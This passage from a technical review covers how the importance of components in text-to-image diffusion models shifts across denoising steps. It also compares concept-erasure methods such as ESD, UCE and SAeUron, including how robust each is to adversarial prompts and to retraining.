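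$$S_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\big(p_j^+(t) - p_j^-(t)\big)$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of steps included. Every step now counts equally, but a feature that matters only briefly still scores low. If its share is 4% with the concept and 1% without it during the first 10 of 50 steps, and doesn't differ afterwards, its score is 0.6%.

Scoring each step separately shows when a component matters, but it can be slow. An attribution graph covers a single step and takes about 40 minutes, so graphs of one feature at all 28 steps of FLUX.1-dev would take almost 19 hours. Each score also measures only effects within one pass through the network, so it leaves out effects that build up over later passes and counts in full any change that later passes undo.

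Following the gradient back from the finished picture would include those later effects. Let $x_t$ be the latent with $t$ steps to go, and $a_t$ the component's output in the pass that turns $x_t$ into $x_{t-1}$. For a measure $M$ of the concept in the finished latent $x_0$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_t} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{t-2}}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial a_t}$$

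The factors from each pass multiply, so a small change that grew by 30% at every pass would be about 320 times as large after 22 passes. If it shrank by 20% at every pass, less than 1% of it would remain. The computation also has to store or recompute the activations of every pass.

Switching a component off at one step and then finishing the picture avoids the approximation. For the 1,368 heads and 28 steps of FLUX.1-dev, this takes 38,304 generations per prompt and starting noise. It can also miss a component that has the same effect at several steps. If a head adds a cat signal at both step 3 and step 4, and either is enough, removing it at only one of them changes nothing. Heads A and B in the made-up cat network are redundant in the same way, but here the redundancy is between two steps of a single head.

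### From text to image in the attribution graphs

Mazur and colleagues scored each step separately. They chose 20 image features, each with its own prompt, and built a graph for each feature at each of the four steps of FLUX.1-schnell. For each of the 80 graphs, they calculated what share of the summed absolute edge sizes came from sources in the text stream. On average, this share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, and the image stream supplied the rest. Edges between the two streams also became rarer. The direction was the same for all 20 features.

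They repeated the analysis on two other models with the same prompts and starting noises, at steps with matching noise levels. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Image share, first step | Image share, last step | Cross-stream edges, first step | Cross-stream edges, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 10.1 | 94.6 | 14.9 | 2.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 22.1 | 93.9 | 10.7 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 8.5 | 63.9 | 21.5 | 12.4 |

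FLUX.1-dev is very similar by the last step. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text stream still supplies 36.1% at the end, and Mazur and colleagues conclude that its text-driven phase lasts longer. They may be right, but the graphs for Stable Diffusion 3.5 are the least faithful of the three and cover only the prompted pass, so the method could explain part of the gap.

The low image share at the start is expected, since the image tokens then contain little but noise. The text share can fall even if the text stream contributes as much as before. If the text stream contributes 9 units and the image stream 1, the text share is 90%. If the image contribution then grows to 158 units while the text contribution stays at 9, the text share falls to 5.4%. The shares also don't show whether the same text features keep contributing or new ones replace them.

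For target features in layer 12, most image-stream edges at the last step came from layers 0, 1 and 4 to 7, while layers 2 and 3 supplied almost none at any step. In the text stream, the shallow layers lost their edges quickly and the deeper ones more slowly. Measured only by the number of edges in the graph, some layers gain influence during denoising and others lose it.

To test the timing on generated images, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the text features for "cat" by −30 in either the first two steps or the last two, using 12 prompts with three starting noises each. Early suppression removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 images, and late suppression removed it from none. In one example with a watercolor cat, suppressing the watercolor features early removed the style, while suppressing them late did not visibly change the image.

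This is the clearest causal evidence that a component's importance changes with the step, but it concerns only text features. By the third step, the partly denoised image may already contain a cat, and features in the image stream could maintain it without the prompt. Suppressing those image features in only the last two steps would show whether they now maintain the cat or whether no feature affects it by then. Mazur and colleagues also ran the suppression test only on FLUX.1-schnell, so the agreement with FLUX.1-dev applies only to the graphs.

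### Dictionaries for a changing network

A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because the activations they describe change with the noise level. One solution is to train separate SAEs for each stage of generation. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, training SAEs on three cross-attention blocks at the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step generation.

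They used other vision models to outline the objects in generated pictures, then labeled each feature with the objects that usually appear where it is active. With these labels, they could map the scene at any of the three stages. To find the palm trees, for example, they looked for positions where the active features had labels close in meaning to "palm trees". Activations from the first step alone predicted the final layout surprisingly well, although the model's own estimate of the finished picture at that point showed nothing recognizable.

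Tinaz and colleagues then intervened at different stages of denoising. To control layout, they added the decoder directions of an object's features inside one quarter of the picture and subtracted them everywhere else. With the prompt "An apple in a basket", this put all the apples in the bottom right. To control style, they added a single feature's direction everywhere. They could control composition in the early stage but not in the middle stage, where they could still change style without affecting the layout. In the final stage, the interventions changed only small details of texture.

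These interventions act on activations inside the network, so they are better evidence about timing than the maps. However, a feature in the early dictionary has no fixed counterpart in the middle one. When an intervention works early and fails later, both the step and the features have changed, so the failure could mean either that the layout no longer responds or that the late dictionary is poor.

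Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, keep one dictionary for all the steps of a layer and give it the timestep instead. Before encoding an activation $x$, they adjust it by

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

with starting values from the model's own timestep adjustment. They trained one such SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α. On new data, the average squared error fell from 0.0126 without the adjustment to 0.0102 with it, while the cosine similarity to the original activations hardly moved, from 0.962 to 0.964. The benefit is real but small, and less than a similar adjustment brought to some of DifFRACT's text-stream transcoders.

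A shared dictionary lets researchers follow one feature through time, but TIDE's training also penalizes differences between neighbouring steps, so its features are steady partly by design. Even so, Huang and colleagues observed an abrupt change in feature activity at the step when contours appear. They show sample edits that erase the Rococo ornament from a building or make a boy look older, and acknowledge that the quality doesn't yet match that of specialized methods.

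SharedSAE extends the idea to several blocks. Lei and Yao trained one dictionary of 10,240 features on four attention blocks and all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion XL. A small adapter for each block converts its activations to a common form, and a learned offset varies with the timestep. Up to 20 features are active at each position. The dictionary explains about 60% of the variance in the activations, so it misses much of what the blocks do.

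For each concept, block and step, Lei and Yao listed the most important features and compared them with those at the first step. In the earliest of the four blocks, the average overlap of the top five features fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during generation, and overlap also fell in the other blocks. The earliest block also lost part of its share of the concept's activity to the middle block and one of the later blocks, though it kept the largest share for most concepts. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, prominent features of the earliest block weakened while features of a later block strengthened.

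This looks like one set of features replacing another. The training works against such a result to some extent, because it includes a penalty that pulls the average features of the blocks together. When Lei and Yao changed only the starting noise, the overlap of the top ten features was 0.525. That measure uses more features and averages over steps, so the comparison is rough, but a concept's features seem to vary about as much between two pictures as they do within one. All of these figures measure activity, so a feature that fades may have already had its effect or may never have mattered.

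The erasure results suggest that averaged scores can be good enough in practice. Lei and Yao used their averaged score to locate ten features per block, then subtracted those features during generation. On 139 prompts for which the unmodified model produced detectable nudity, one picture still triggered the detector, because of a visible foot. On a separate set of 142 prompts, also used in earlier work, the number of pictures with detections fell from 59 to 1, compared with 16 for the best earlier method. The amount subtracted is proportional to a feature's current activation, so little or nothing is subtracted once a feature fades. A fixed list can therefore work even if the active features change, as long as it contains features from every stage that matters.

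Styles were harder to erase. For cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e, Van Gogh and watercolour, raising the number of features from 10 to 50 per block generally weakened the style further but did not remove it completely. Lei and Yao think this is because style is spread over colour, light, texture and contours throughout the picture. When they generated pictures from the prompts they had used to find the features, the styles faded much more, which suggests that the main difficulty is finding the right features.

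When the researchers suppressed an object, its outline sometimes remained. For example, a person might appear with the same shape as a suppressed horse or motorcycle, or in the same place. Lei and Yao attribute this to the layout, which forms early and persists. The result also suggests that the located features affect which object appears more than where it appears.

### Switching the prompt partway through

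Changing the prompt during generation shows when the text stops affecting the image, but it doesn't score individual components. In *eDiff-I* (2022), switching the prompt during the last 7% of denoising left the image the same, while switching it during the first 40% changed the image completely. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) divides denoising into a stage for overall shape and a stage for details, and reports that the prompt affects the image mainly in the shape stage.

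The two stages can use different prompts. In *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025), a midday scene with a wolf and a bat came out correctly when generation began with a prompt for a dog and a bird and later switched to the intended animals. The early prompt set the scene and the rough shapes, and the later one turned the dog into a wolf.

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, measured this for about 800 combinations of concept and context on five models. Generation started with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switched at a chosen step to one that added the concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then checked whether the person was old. The researchers repeated this with 100 starting noises at every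 step, and discarded noises that produced the concept under the neutral prompt, since these would have counted as successes.

They express time as $\tau$, which runs from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and define $\tau_{50}$ as the latest point at which the switch still succeeds in at least half of the pictures. A large value means that the concept has to enter early. For accessories such as glasses, $\tau_{50}$ was 0.41 in Stable Diffusion XL, so the switch could still add them about half the time with only 41% of the steps remaining. For 70% success, the switch had to come by 0.53.

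Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter earliest, age and gender in the middle, and accessories usually last. For accessories, $\tau_{50}$ was 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. In general, concepts had to enter earlier in the two rectified flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. But $\tau$ counts steps, and two models can have different amounts of noise left at the same $\tau$. A comparison at equal noise levels, like the one Mazur and colleagues made, would show how much of the difference comes from the schedule.

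How late in denoising the prompt can add a concept also depends on the setting. In Stable Diffusion XL, the prompt could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, and hospital scrubs to a person in a hospital later than to a person in the street. If the picture already suits the concept, a small change late in denoising may be enough, while adding a horse to a living room requires a different composition.

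Switching back to the neutral prompt to remove a concept stopped working considerably earlier in denoising than switching prompts to add one. Sammani and colleagues suggest that the first steps commit the model to the concept. The test may also be too weak, because an old person already fits "a photo of a person", so the neutral prompt doesn't steer the model towards a younger one. Switching to "a young person" would be a stronger test.

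Timing can also be used to steer generation. Sammani and colleagues edited images in Stable Diffusion XL by switching the prompt at the step where insertion succeeds at a chosen rate. They tested 88 pairs of prompts with 20 starting noises each. Both measures below come from CLIP, and higher is better.

| Edit | Similarity to the original picture | Agreement with the requested change |
|---|---|---|
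| Switch at 30% success | 0.934 | 0.101 |
| Switch at 50% success | 0.889 | 0.139 |
| Switch at 70% success | 0.835 | 0.168 |
| Switch at 90% success | 0.768 | 0.196 |
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.063 |

Switching earlier makes the requested change stronger but preserves less of the original. Switching at 50% did better on both measures than the two existing editing methods, without access to any internal component. The comparison somewhat favours switching, since NTI+P2P was built to edit real photographs, which have no known starting noise.

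### Readable at a step, or still changeable

A detail is readable at a step if someone can predict it from the activations, and changeable if an intervention at that step can still alter it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Tinaz and colleagues could predict the layout during the first step, and they could also move objects elsewhere in the same early stage. An early prediction therefore shows where the generation is heading if nobody intervenes.

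Yamamoto and colleagues used an activation oracle, which answers questions about the coming picture, to test what is readable at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The oracle's accuracy stayed about the same for details named in the prompt, but tended to improve during denoising for details the prompt left open. Of these open details, accuracy improved little for layout, lighting and viewpoint, which suggests that they were already readable at step 6. It improved a great deal for textures, exact identities of objects, clothing, hair and colours. Most of the gain for colour and material came between steps 6 and 13, and most of the gain for the number of objects came between steps 13 and 21.

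High accuracy at step 6 is good evidence that the information is present, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is missing, because the oracle might fail to extract it. Each step has its own oracle, trained once, so some of the differences between steps may come from the training runs.

Colour shows why the two properties need separate tests. With prompt switching, colour was among the concepts that had to enter the prompt earliest, yet the oracle became much better at reading it after step 6. There may be a period when the prompt can no longer reliably change a colour that the oracle can't yet read. However, one experiment tested whether a new prompt could impose a colour on a table, while the other tested whether the oracle could read whatever colours the model had produced by itself. Nobody has applied both tests to the same pictures.

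Whether a concept can still be changed also depends on the intervention. In prompt-switching experiments, style is among the earliest concepts to become fixed, but Tinaz and colleagues could still alter it in the middle of denoising. The experiments used different models as well as different interventions. A new prompt can act only through the text, whose influence falls during denoising, whereas adding a style direction to the activations changes the image representation directly. A failed prompt switch therefore shows that the text can no longer change the result, but other components may still be able to.

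The same distinction limits what these experiments can show about components. Prompt switching gives the same result whether a concept becomes fixed because the components that produced it have stopped working or because they keep reproducing what is already in the latent. In the second case, the same components would be responsible until the end of denoising.

### Models with one, four or 28 steps

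Much of the evidence comes from models trained to generate images in very few steps. The question hardly arises for a one-step generator such as SDXL Turbo, because a single pass determines layout, objects and texture. Any specialization must therefore be across layers. The features found in such a model may correspond to a mixture of features that a multi-step model uses at different steps.

FLUX.1-schnell has four steps, so its "first two steps" are half of the generation. The cat experiment therefore can't show whether the text loses influence gradually or at a particular moment. Late suppression also has only two passes to take effect. In a 28-step model, the last half contains 14 passes, over which small changes could accumulate. But a longer generation also gives the model more chances to correct for early changes, so early suppression might work less well.

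Two results suggest that the difference is only partial. FLUX.1-dev showed nearly the same shift from text to image as FLUX.1-schnell at matching noise levels. When Xu and colleagues added features from a one-step SANA model's dictionaries at every step of the multi-step version, the gain was almost as large. The features remained useful over a whole generation, although the experiment doesn't show at which steps they had their effect.

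Locating features may be less reliable in models that use many denoising steps. Lei and Yao found that the top features for a concept overlapped by 0.525 between starting noises in the 50-step model, compared with 0.737 with the one-step dictionaries. They suspect that random differences accumulate over the longer denoising process. A ranking for a 50-step model should therefore be based on many starting noises.

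### An experiment that would settle it

Existing studies either follow components without testing them at each step, or change the generation at each step without comparing components. Combining the two approaches would answer the question. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a good candidate because it already has oracles for an early, a middle and a late step. An experimenter could divide the 28 steps into three stages around these and rank all components for an attribute, such as door colour, separately in each stage. Each of the three top sets would then be tested in every stage, by replacing its outputs with those from a second generation with the other colour, for a total of nine conditions. Including a set ranked by average score would add three more.

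If one set of components serves the whole generation, the set found in the early stage should work as well in the middle stage as the set found there. If each stage has its own components, each set should work best in the stage it came from. For a fair comparison, interventions on the different sets should change the activations by equal amounts.

Each stage also needs an upper limit, found by swapping every component during that stage alone. If even this changes the colour in only 5% of pictures, the colour can no longer be changed at that stage, and the failure of a smaller set doesn't show which components are responsible. The test should include layout, objects, styles and textures, because a stage that is too late for one may be the right time for another. Running it on both FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev would also show whether a map of components from a four-step model is useful for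 a 28-step one.

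## Does removing the located components remove the concept?

Erasure is both a practical use of a component ranking and a demanding test of it. If a few features produce the style of Van Gogh, suppressing them should leave a model that can't paint like Van Gogh but can still do everything else. If the style survives, either the ranking omitted some components or other components can take over, as heads A and B can in the made-up cat network.

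A successful erasure meets three conditions. The model no longer generates the concept when a prompt asks for it. The model can still generate other concepts, including closely related ones. And the erased concept does not return when someone rewords the prompt, supplies another kind of input or trains the model further.

Most published figures cover only removal and retention. Researchers usually measure removal by generating pictures from prompts that name the concept and calculating the share in which a classifier doesn't recognise it. A ruined picture also counts as a removal by this measure, so a removal figure means little without a retention figure.

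### Erasing without attribution

ESD, UCE and EraseAnything change a model without first scoring its components, so they show what located removal has to beat.

ESD fine-tunes the U-Net so that the concept's name pushes the picture away from the concept. It keeps a frozen copy of the model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains the new weights $\theta$ toward this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) \;\rightarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

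The bracketed term is what the concept's name adds to the predicted noise, and $\eta$ sets how strongly ESD reverses it. ESD trains the weights to reproduce classifier-free guidance with its sign flipped. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers.

UCE needs no training and calculates new key and value projections for the cross-attention layers in one step. For the concept's words, such as "Van Gogh", the new projections give the output that the old ones gave for a replacement, such as "painting". For a list of words to preserve, the output stays as close as possible to the original. UCE edits the same layers for every concept because the text enters the model there.

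EraseAnything was the first of these methods built for FLUX.1, where joint attention leaves no separate cross-attention layers to edit. It trains a LoRA adapter, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the training nests one optimisation problem inside another and uses a contrastive loss, which pulls some representations together and pushes others apart. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EraseAnything as fine-tuning combined with changes to attention.

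### Suppressing a concept's features

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, erase concepts by suppressing features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). To decide where to train the SAEs, they disabled each cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion in turn and checked what was missing from the images. Disabling block up.1.2 removed the style almost entirely, and disabling its neighbour up.1.1 did the most damage to objects. They trained one SAE on each of these two blocks, using activations from every denoising step. Each SAE has 20,480 features, of which about 32 are active at each position, and leaves 18% to 20% of the variance unexplained.

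Cywiński and Deja find the features for a concept $c$ by comparing pictures that contain it, $D_c$, with pictures that don't. A feature's score is its share of the total activation on pictures with the concept minus its share on pictures without it. They score features separately at each denoising step, so their method can suppress different features early and late. Lei and Yao later averaged the same difference over steps in SharedSAE. Cywiński and Deja discard features that never fire or fire too often, and take the highest-scoring ones that remain. A style needs one feature per step, and an object needs 1.9 on average. The top features for dogs include some that respond to ears or paws.

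During generation, the method changes a selected feature $i$ only where its activation $z_i$ is above its average over all the comparison pictures, $D$. If $\mu(i,t,D)$ is that average at step $t$, and $\mu(i,t,D_c)$ the average over pictures of the concept, the rule is

$$z_i \leftarrow \gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,z_i \quad \text{if } z_i > \mu(i,t,D)$$

The multiplier $\gamma_c$ is negative. Suppose $\gamma_c = -1$ and a feature for a brick-like style has an average activation of 0.5 overall and 2 on pictures in that style. A patch with an activation of 0.4, below the overall average, stays as it is. At a patch with an activation of 3, the new value is $-1 \times 2 \times 3 = -6$, so the decoder subtracts six units of the brick direction instead of adding three.

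Cywiński and Deja call this ablation, but it does much more than switch a feature off. They tuned $\gamma_c$ separately for each object, with values from −1 for waterfalls to −30 for cats. An intervention that strong could also cancel what other components contribute to the concept. Successful removal therefore shows that the feature's direction controls the concept, but not that the feature was its only source.

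They tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, and took the results for other methods from the benchmark. The table gives percentages, with retention measured both within the erased concept's category and in the other category. SalUn, another method in the comparison, fine-tunes only the weights that a saliency map selects, so it also locates specific weights before erasing a concept.

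| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |

SAeUron removes slightly fewer styles than ESD and UCE but preserves far more of everything else. It is weaker on objects. The classifier still recognises the erased object in about a fifth of the pictures, and SalUn, which locates weights before fine-tuning them, does better on all three object measures. But locating weights first doesn't guarantee a good result. SHS also selects the weights it changes, and it removes 80.7% of objects and keeps only 81.2% of the others.

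The style features also separate well from each other. When Cywiński and Deja suppressed 49 of the 50 styles together, the classifier still recognised the remaining style in 96.7% of its pictures. They tested three random choices of styles to remove, so the result covers few retained styles, but heavy overlap between the features would probably have lowered the recognition rate.

Removal depends on the SAE's training data. With an SAE trained on half of the styles, the method removed 99.8% of those styles but only 51.0% of the others, and it damaged retention when the target style was not in the training data. Whether a concept can be erased from the same generator can therefore depend on which SAE is used.

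Later methods train the dictionary to represent concepts in a chosen way. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses concept labels during training to tie each concept to a single feature. It reports gains over the best earlier SAE method of 9.22% on UnlearnCanvas objects and 28.4% in accuracy after removing nine objects in sequence. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) lets a concept occupy many features but trains different concepts to have distinct patterns. These changes may make erasure more precise, but they make it weaker evidence about the generator. If labels can force a concept into one feature, finding it there is evidence about the dictionary more than about how the generator had organised the concept.

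### Subtracting a concept from the prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, apply an SAE to the text encoder instead. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained it on the output of the encoder's tenth layer out of twelve. A user describes the concept in words, and the SAE converts the description's encoding $x_C$ into a sparse list of features, $\mathrm{ENC}(x_C)$. The method then adds a multiple of the decoded features to the encoded prompt $x$:

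$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\mathrm{ENC}(x_C)\big)$$

A negative $\lambda$ removes the concept, and a positive one adds it. There is no need to rank features, because the description activates the ones to subtract.

The main test measured nudity in pictures generated from I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures that still showed nudity, first on I2P and then averaged over four sets of adversarial prompts. The last column gives the CLIP score on ordinary captions.

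| Method | I2P | Adversarial sets | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 17.8 | 87.1 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 2.87 | 16.5 | 30.2 |
| UCE | 0.87 | 17.1 | 30.2 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74 | 27.0 | 30.1 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36 | 4.3 | 30.8 |

A negative prompt is text that replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, so that generation moves away from what the text describes. This technique doesn't locate any components, yet it comes within 0.4 points of Concept Steerers on I2P. That comparison also somewhat favours Concept Steerers, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained this SAE on the I2P prompts. Concept Steerers has a clear advantage on the adversarial sets.

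Kim and Ghadiyaram chose the text encoder partly because many generators share one, so they can reuse an SAE across generators. They show examples on SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-dev. Like the text-encoder SAE of Olson and colleagues, their method locates the concept in the encoded prompt rather than the computation that generates it in the image.

FLUX.1 Kontext, the image-editing version of FLUX.1, takes a reference picture as well as text. Yang and colleagues found that removing a concept from the text side left the model able to reproduce it from a reference picture. They also measured attention on ten prompts. In ordinary generation, text dominated the flow into the image only during about the first three steps. During editing, the reference picture dominated for most of the process.

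Their own method therefore looks for the concept in the image as it is being generated. It compares each patch with stored patches from unsafe images and restricts attention around any matches. They report erasure rates of 91% for generation and 77% for editing. Where a concept needs to be erased thus depends on which inputs the model accepts.

### What locating gains and what it costs

Once its SAEs are trained, SAeUron needs only a new set of scores to erase another concept, and it slows generation by 1.9%. Training the two SAEs took about 87 hours on one GPU. By the timings of Nguyen and colleagues, this approach takes less total time than ESD after more than 50 concepts, but it takes thousands of concepts to save time over CAD and UCE, which are much faster than ESD.

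Removing located components also lets a developer inspect them first. Before suppressing the features for dogs, for example, a developer can look at where they activate and notice one that responds to the fur of every animal. Fine-tuning doesn't produce a comparable list of changes to inspect. This inspection is limited because the pictures that activate a feature don't always show what it does to the output.

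It is much less clear whether locating components helps preserve other concepts. CAD damaged other objects more than UCE did, while SAeUron damaged them far less on UnlearnCanvas. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) also measured retention in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, using ten objects and three styles. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier still recognised the concepts that UCE and ESD should have preserved.

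| Experiment | UCE | ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 78.9 | 51.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | 75.0 | 70.4 |
| UnlearnCanvas, objects | 39.4 | 55.8 |

UCE preserves more than ESD in two of these experiments and less in the third. The concepts, settings and classifiers differ, so the absolute figures aren't comparable. But the ranking of these two fixed methods changes between experiments, so a located method's lead over one of them in a single benchmark is weak evidence about locating in general. The published tables also compare complete methods, which differ in how they intervene as well as where.

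### Unsafe content

Most people would agree on whether a picture contains a parachute, but "unsafe" has no such clear boundary. Zhang and colleagues define risky content as whatever a generator's operator prohibits under its own policy, and they measure it with automatic detectors. Two operators may disagree about whether a bare shoulder is unsafe, and we can't tell which of them is right by examining the network's components.

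Cywiński and Deja tested the removal of nudity on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, using NudeNet to detect it. For this test, they trained an SAE on 30,000 ordinary captions and two prompts for naked people. Much of what nudity detectors count also appears in harmless pictures, such as those of athletes or a day at the beach, so the second column of the table leaves out armpits, bellies and feet.

| Method | All detections | Without armpits, bellies and feet | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
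|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 743 | 362 | 31.34 |
| UCE | 182 | 62 | 30.85 |
| ESD-u | 123 | 42 | 30.21 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 | 30.89 |

More than half of the original detections are of these less telling body parts. SAeUron is also far ahead in the second column, so its lead doesn't depend on them. SharedSAE did about as well on similar prompts.

Removing nudity could also damage ordinary pictures of people, because clothed and unclothed figures share skin and body shape. A CLIP score averaged over all captions could hide this damage. SAeUron lowered the average by 0.45, but if a quarter of the captions described people and the whole loss fell on those, their score would have dropped by 1.8. Developers would need separate retention tests for swimmers, babies, medical drawings and classical statues. Removing a style raises the same problem for painters with similar styles, but users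 request pictures of people far more often.

### Memorised training images

Some generators reproduce particular training pictures almost exactly. A single picture is a more definite target than a concept, so it might be easier to locate precisely. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024) searched the value layers of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention for neurons that activated unusually strongly on a memorised picture's caption, then checked which of these affected the copying.

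Switching off a few neurons was often enough to stop an exact copy. Stopping a copy of only part of a picture, such as its background, usually required switching off more. For some prompts, the neurons were spread over many layers, and switching off even a large number of them didn't stop the copying.

Hintersdorf also co-led *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), which disputes this. They used about 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to test whether the pictures were gone after applying NeMo or a second method, which prunes weights in the feed-forward layers. Both methods had stopped most or all copying from the original captions. But with other inputs, the pruned models reproduced nearly all of the pictures after NeMo and most of them after the second method. The same procedure did not reproduce pictures that the model had never memorised, so the inputs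 can't have supplied the missing content.

Kowalczuk and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a memorised picture has a small, fixed location in the network. Inputs that reproduce the same picture lie far apart in the space of encoded prompts. They also produce different activations. Even for one picture, the weights selected for pruning vary with the input and the pruning method.

The first two results are strong evidence that NeMo's neurons connect a particular caption to a picture rather than store the picture. They don't rule out a small set of weights elsewhere that stores it, because different inputs could reach the same later weights by different routes, and each pruning method searches only one kind of layer. Disagreement between the methods is even weaker evidence against such a set, since it could come from redundancy or from unreliable rankings. Fine-tuning the whole model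 against the inputs that brought the pictures back removed them more reliably than pruning did.

These results don't transfer directly to concepts. Stopping a model from copying one photograph of a car should leave it able to draw cars, while erasing "car" should not. Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that methods for erasing concepts are unsuitable for memorised pictures. But the experiment shows that testing only the original prompt is weak evidence of removal, because a location found with one kind of prompt may be specific to that prompt.

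### Blocking a concept or deleting it

Erased concepts can return under adversarially chosen prompts, but that alone doesn't show how much of the concept a model retains, so Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure can work. In avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when the prompt names it but keeps the ability to generate it. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept from any input.

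To tell them apart, they tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several ways. In one test, the original model ran the first five of 50 denoising steps for the concept and the erased model ran the rest. An erased model that blocks only the concept's name might still complete a picture of the concept from that start. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, using the higher of two results for adversarial inputs. The last column is for unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely, and STEREO fine-tunes it against adversarial prompts.

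| Method | Concept named in the prompt | Picture begun by the original model | Adversarial input | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all four methods look successful. In the other tests, UCE and ESD mostly make the model avoid the concept, while gradient ascent comes closest to destroying it. UCE's result makes sense because it changes only how the cross-attention layers process the prompt's words.

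The more thorough methods also did much more damage to unrelated concepts. A model that has become worse at generating images in general will also fail to generate the erased concept, so the low figures for gradient ascent could partly reflect this general damage rather than destruction of the concept itself.

No single test was enough to classify a method. When the original model ran ten steps instead of five, the concept returned in 21.2% of STEREO's pictures but only 3.2% of those from gradient ascent. A model edited with task vectors, another fine-tuning method, resisted adversarial inputs but still filled in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) tested whether any likely starting noise still led to a good picture of an erased concept, which should not happen if the concept were gone. Such noise existed for many erasure methods,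 across several categories of concept.

None of the seven methods in the comparison ranks components by attribution. SAE methods change activations during generation and leave the weights unchanged, so they can block a concept but can't delete it. Cywiński and Deja accept that their method is useful only where users have no direct access to the model, since anyone running the model themselves could leave out the suppression. Suppressing attention heads has the same limitation.

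Blocking can still be robust while it is in place. When Cywiński and Deja attacked SAeUron with adversarial prompts for styles, its removal rate barely fell. For objects, the measured rate fell a lot, but the average CLIP similarity between picture and object name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240, and the sample pictures did not contain the object. They explain that nothing replaced the suppressed object, so the classifier, which has to name some object, gave almost random answers. Each chance match was then counted as a successful attack. An operator that runs the generator on its own servers may therefore need just a good block, while only deletion would last in a model whose weights anyone can download.

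Methods that zero weights, such as CAD and *ConceptPrune*, could in principle delete a concept. The pruned models that still contained memorised pictures are a reason to doubt that this happens in practice, but CAD uses a different score and targets concepts rather than memorised pictures. CAD's low recognition rates were measured with prompts that name the erased object, and UCE also does well on that test.

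Training the erased model again would be a more direct test, but none of the tests by Lu and colleagues does this. Suppose an experimenter trains two copies of a small generator, one on a full set of pictures and one on the same set without parachutes. They erase "parachute" from the first copy by zeroing its highest-scoring weights, then train both copies on a few pictures of parachutes and count the updates each takes to draw one. If the copy first trained without parachutes takes 1,000 updates and the erased copy takes 50, most of the knowledge survived the erasure. If they take about the same number, deletion is the better explanation, provided that both copies learn some other new object equally fast. Without that check, general damage could slow the erased copy and be mistaken for forgetting.

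To test whether the zeroed weights stored the concept, the experimenter could repeat the retraining while holding them at zero. If parachutes returned just as quickly, the surviving knowledge must lie in other weights, and the ranking had found weights the model used to reach the concept rather than those that stored it. Comparisons with zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen weights and with erasing parachutes using ESD would show whether locating the weights made the removal last longer.
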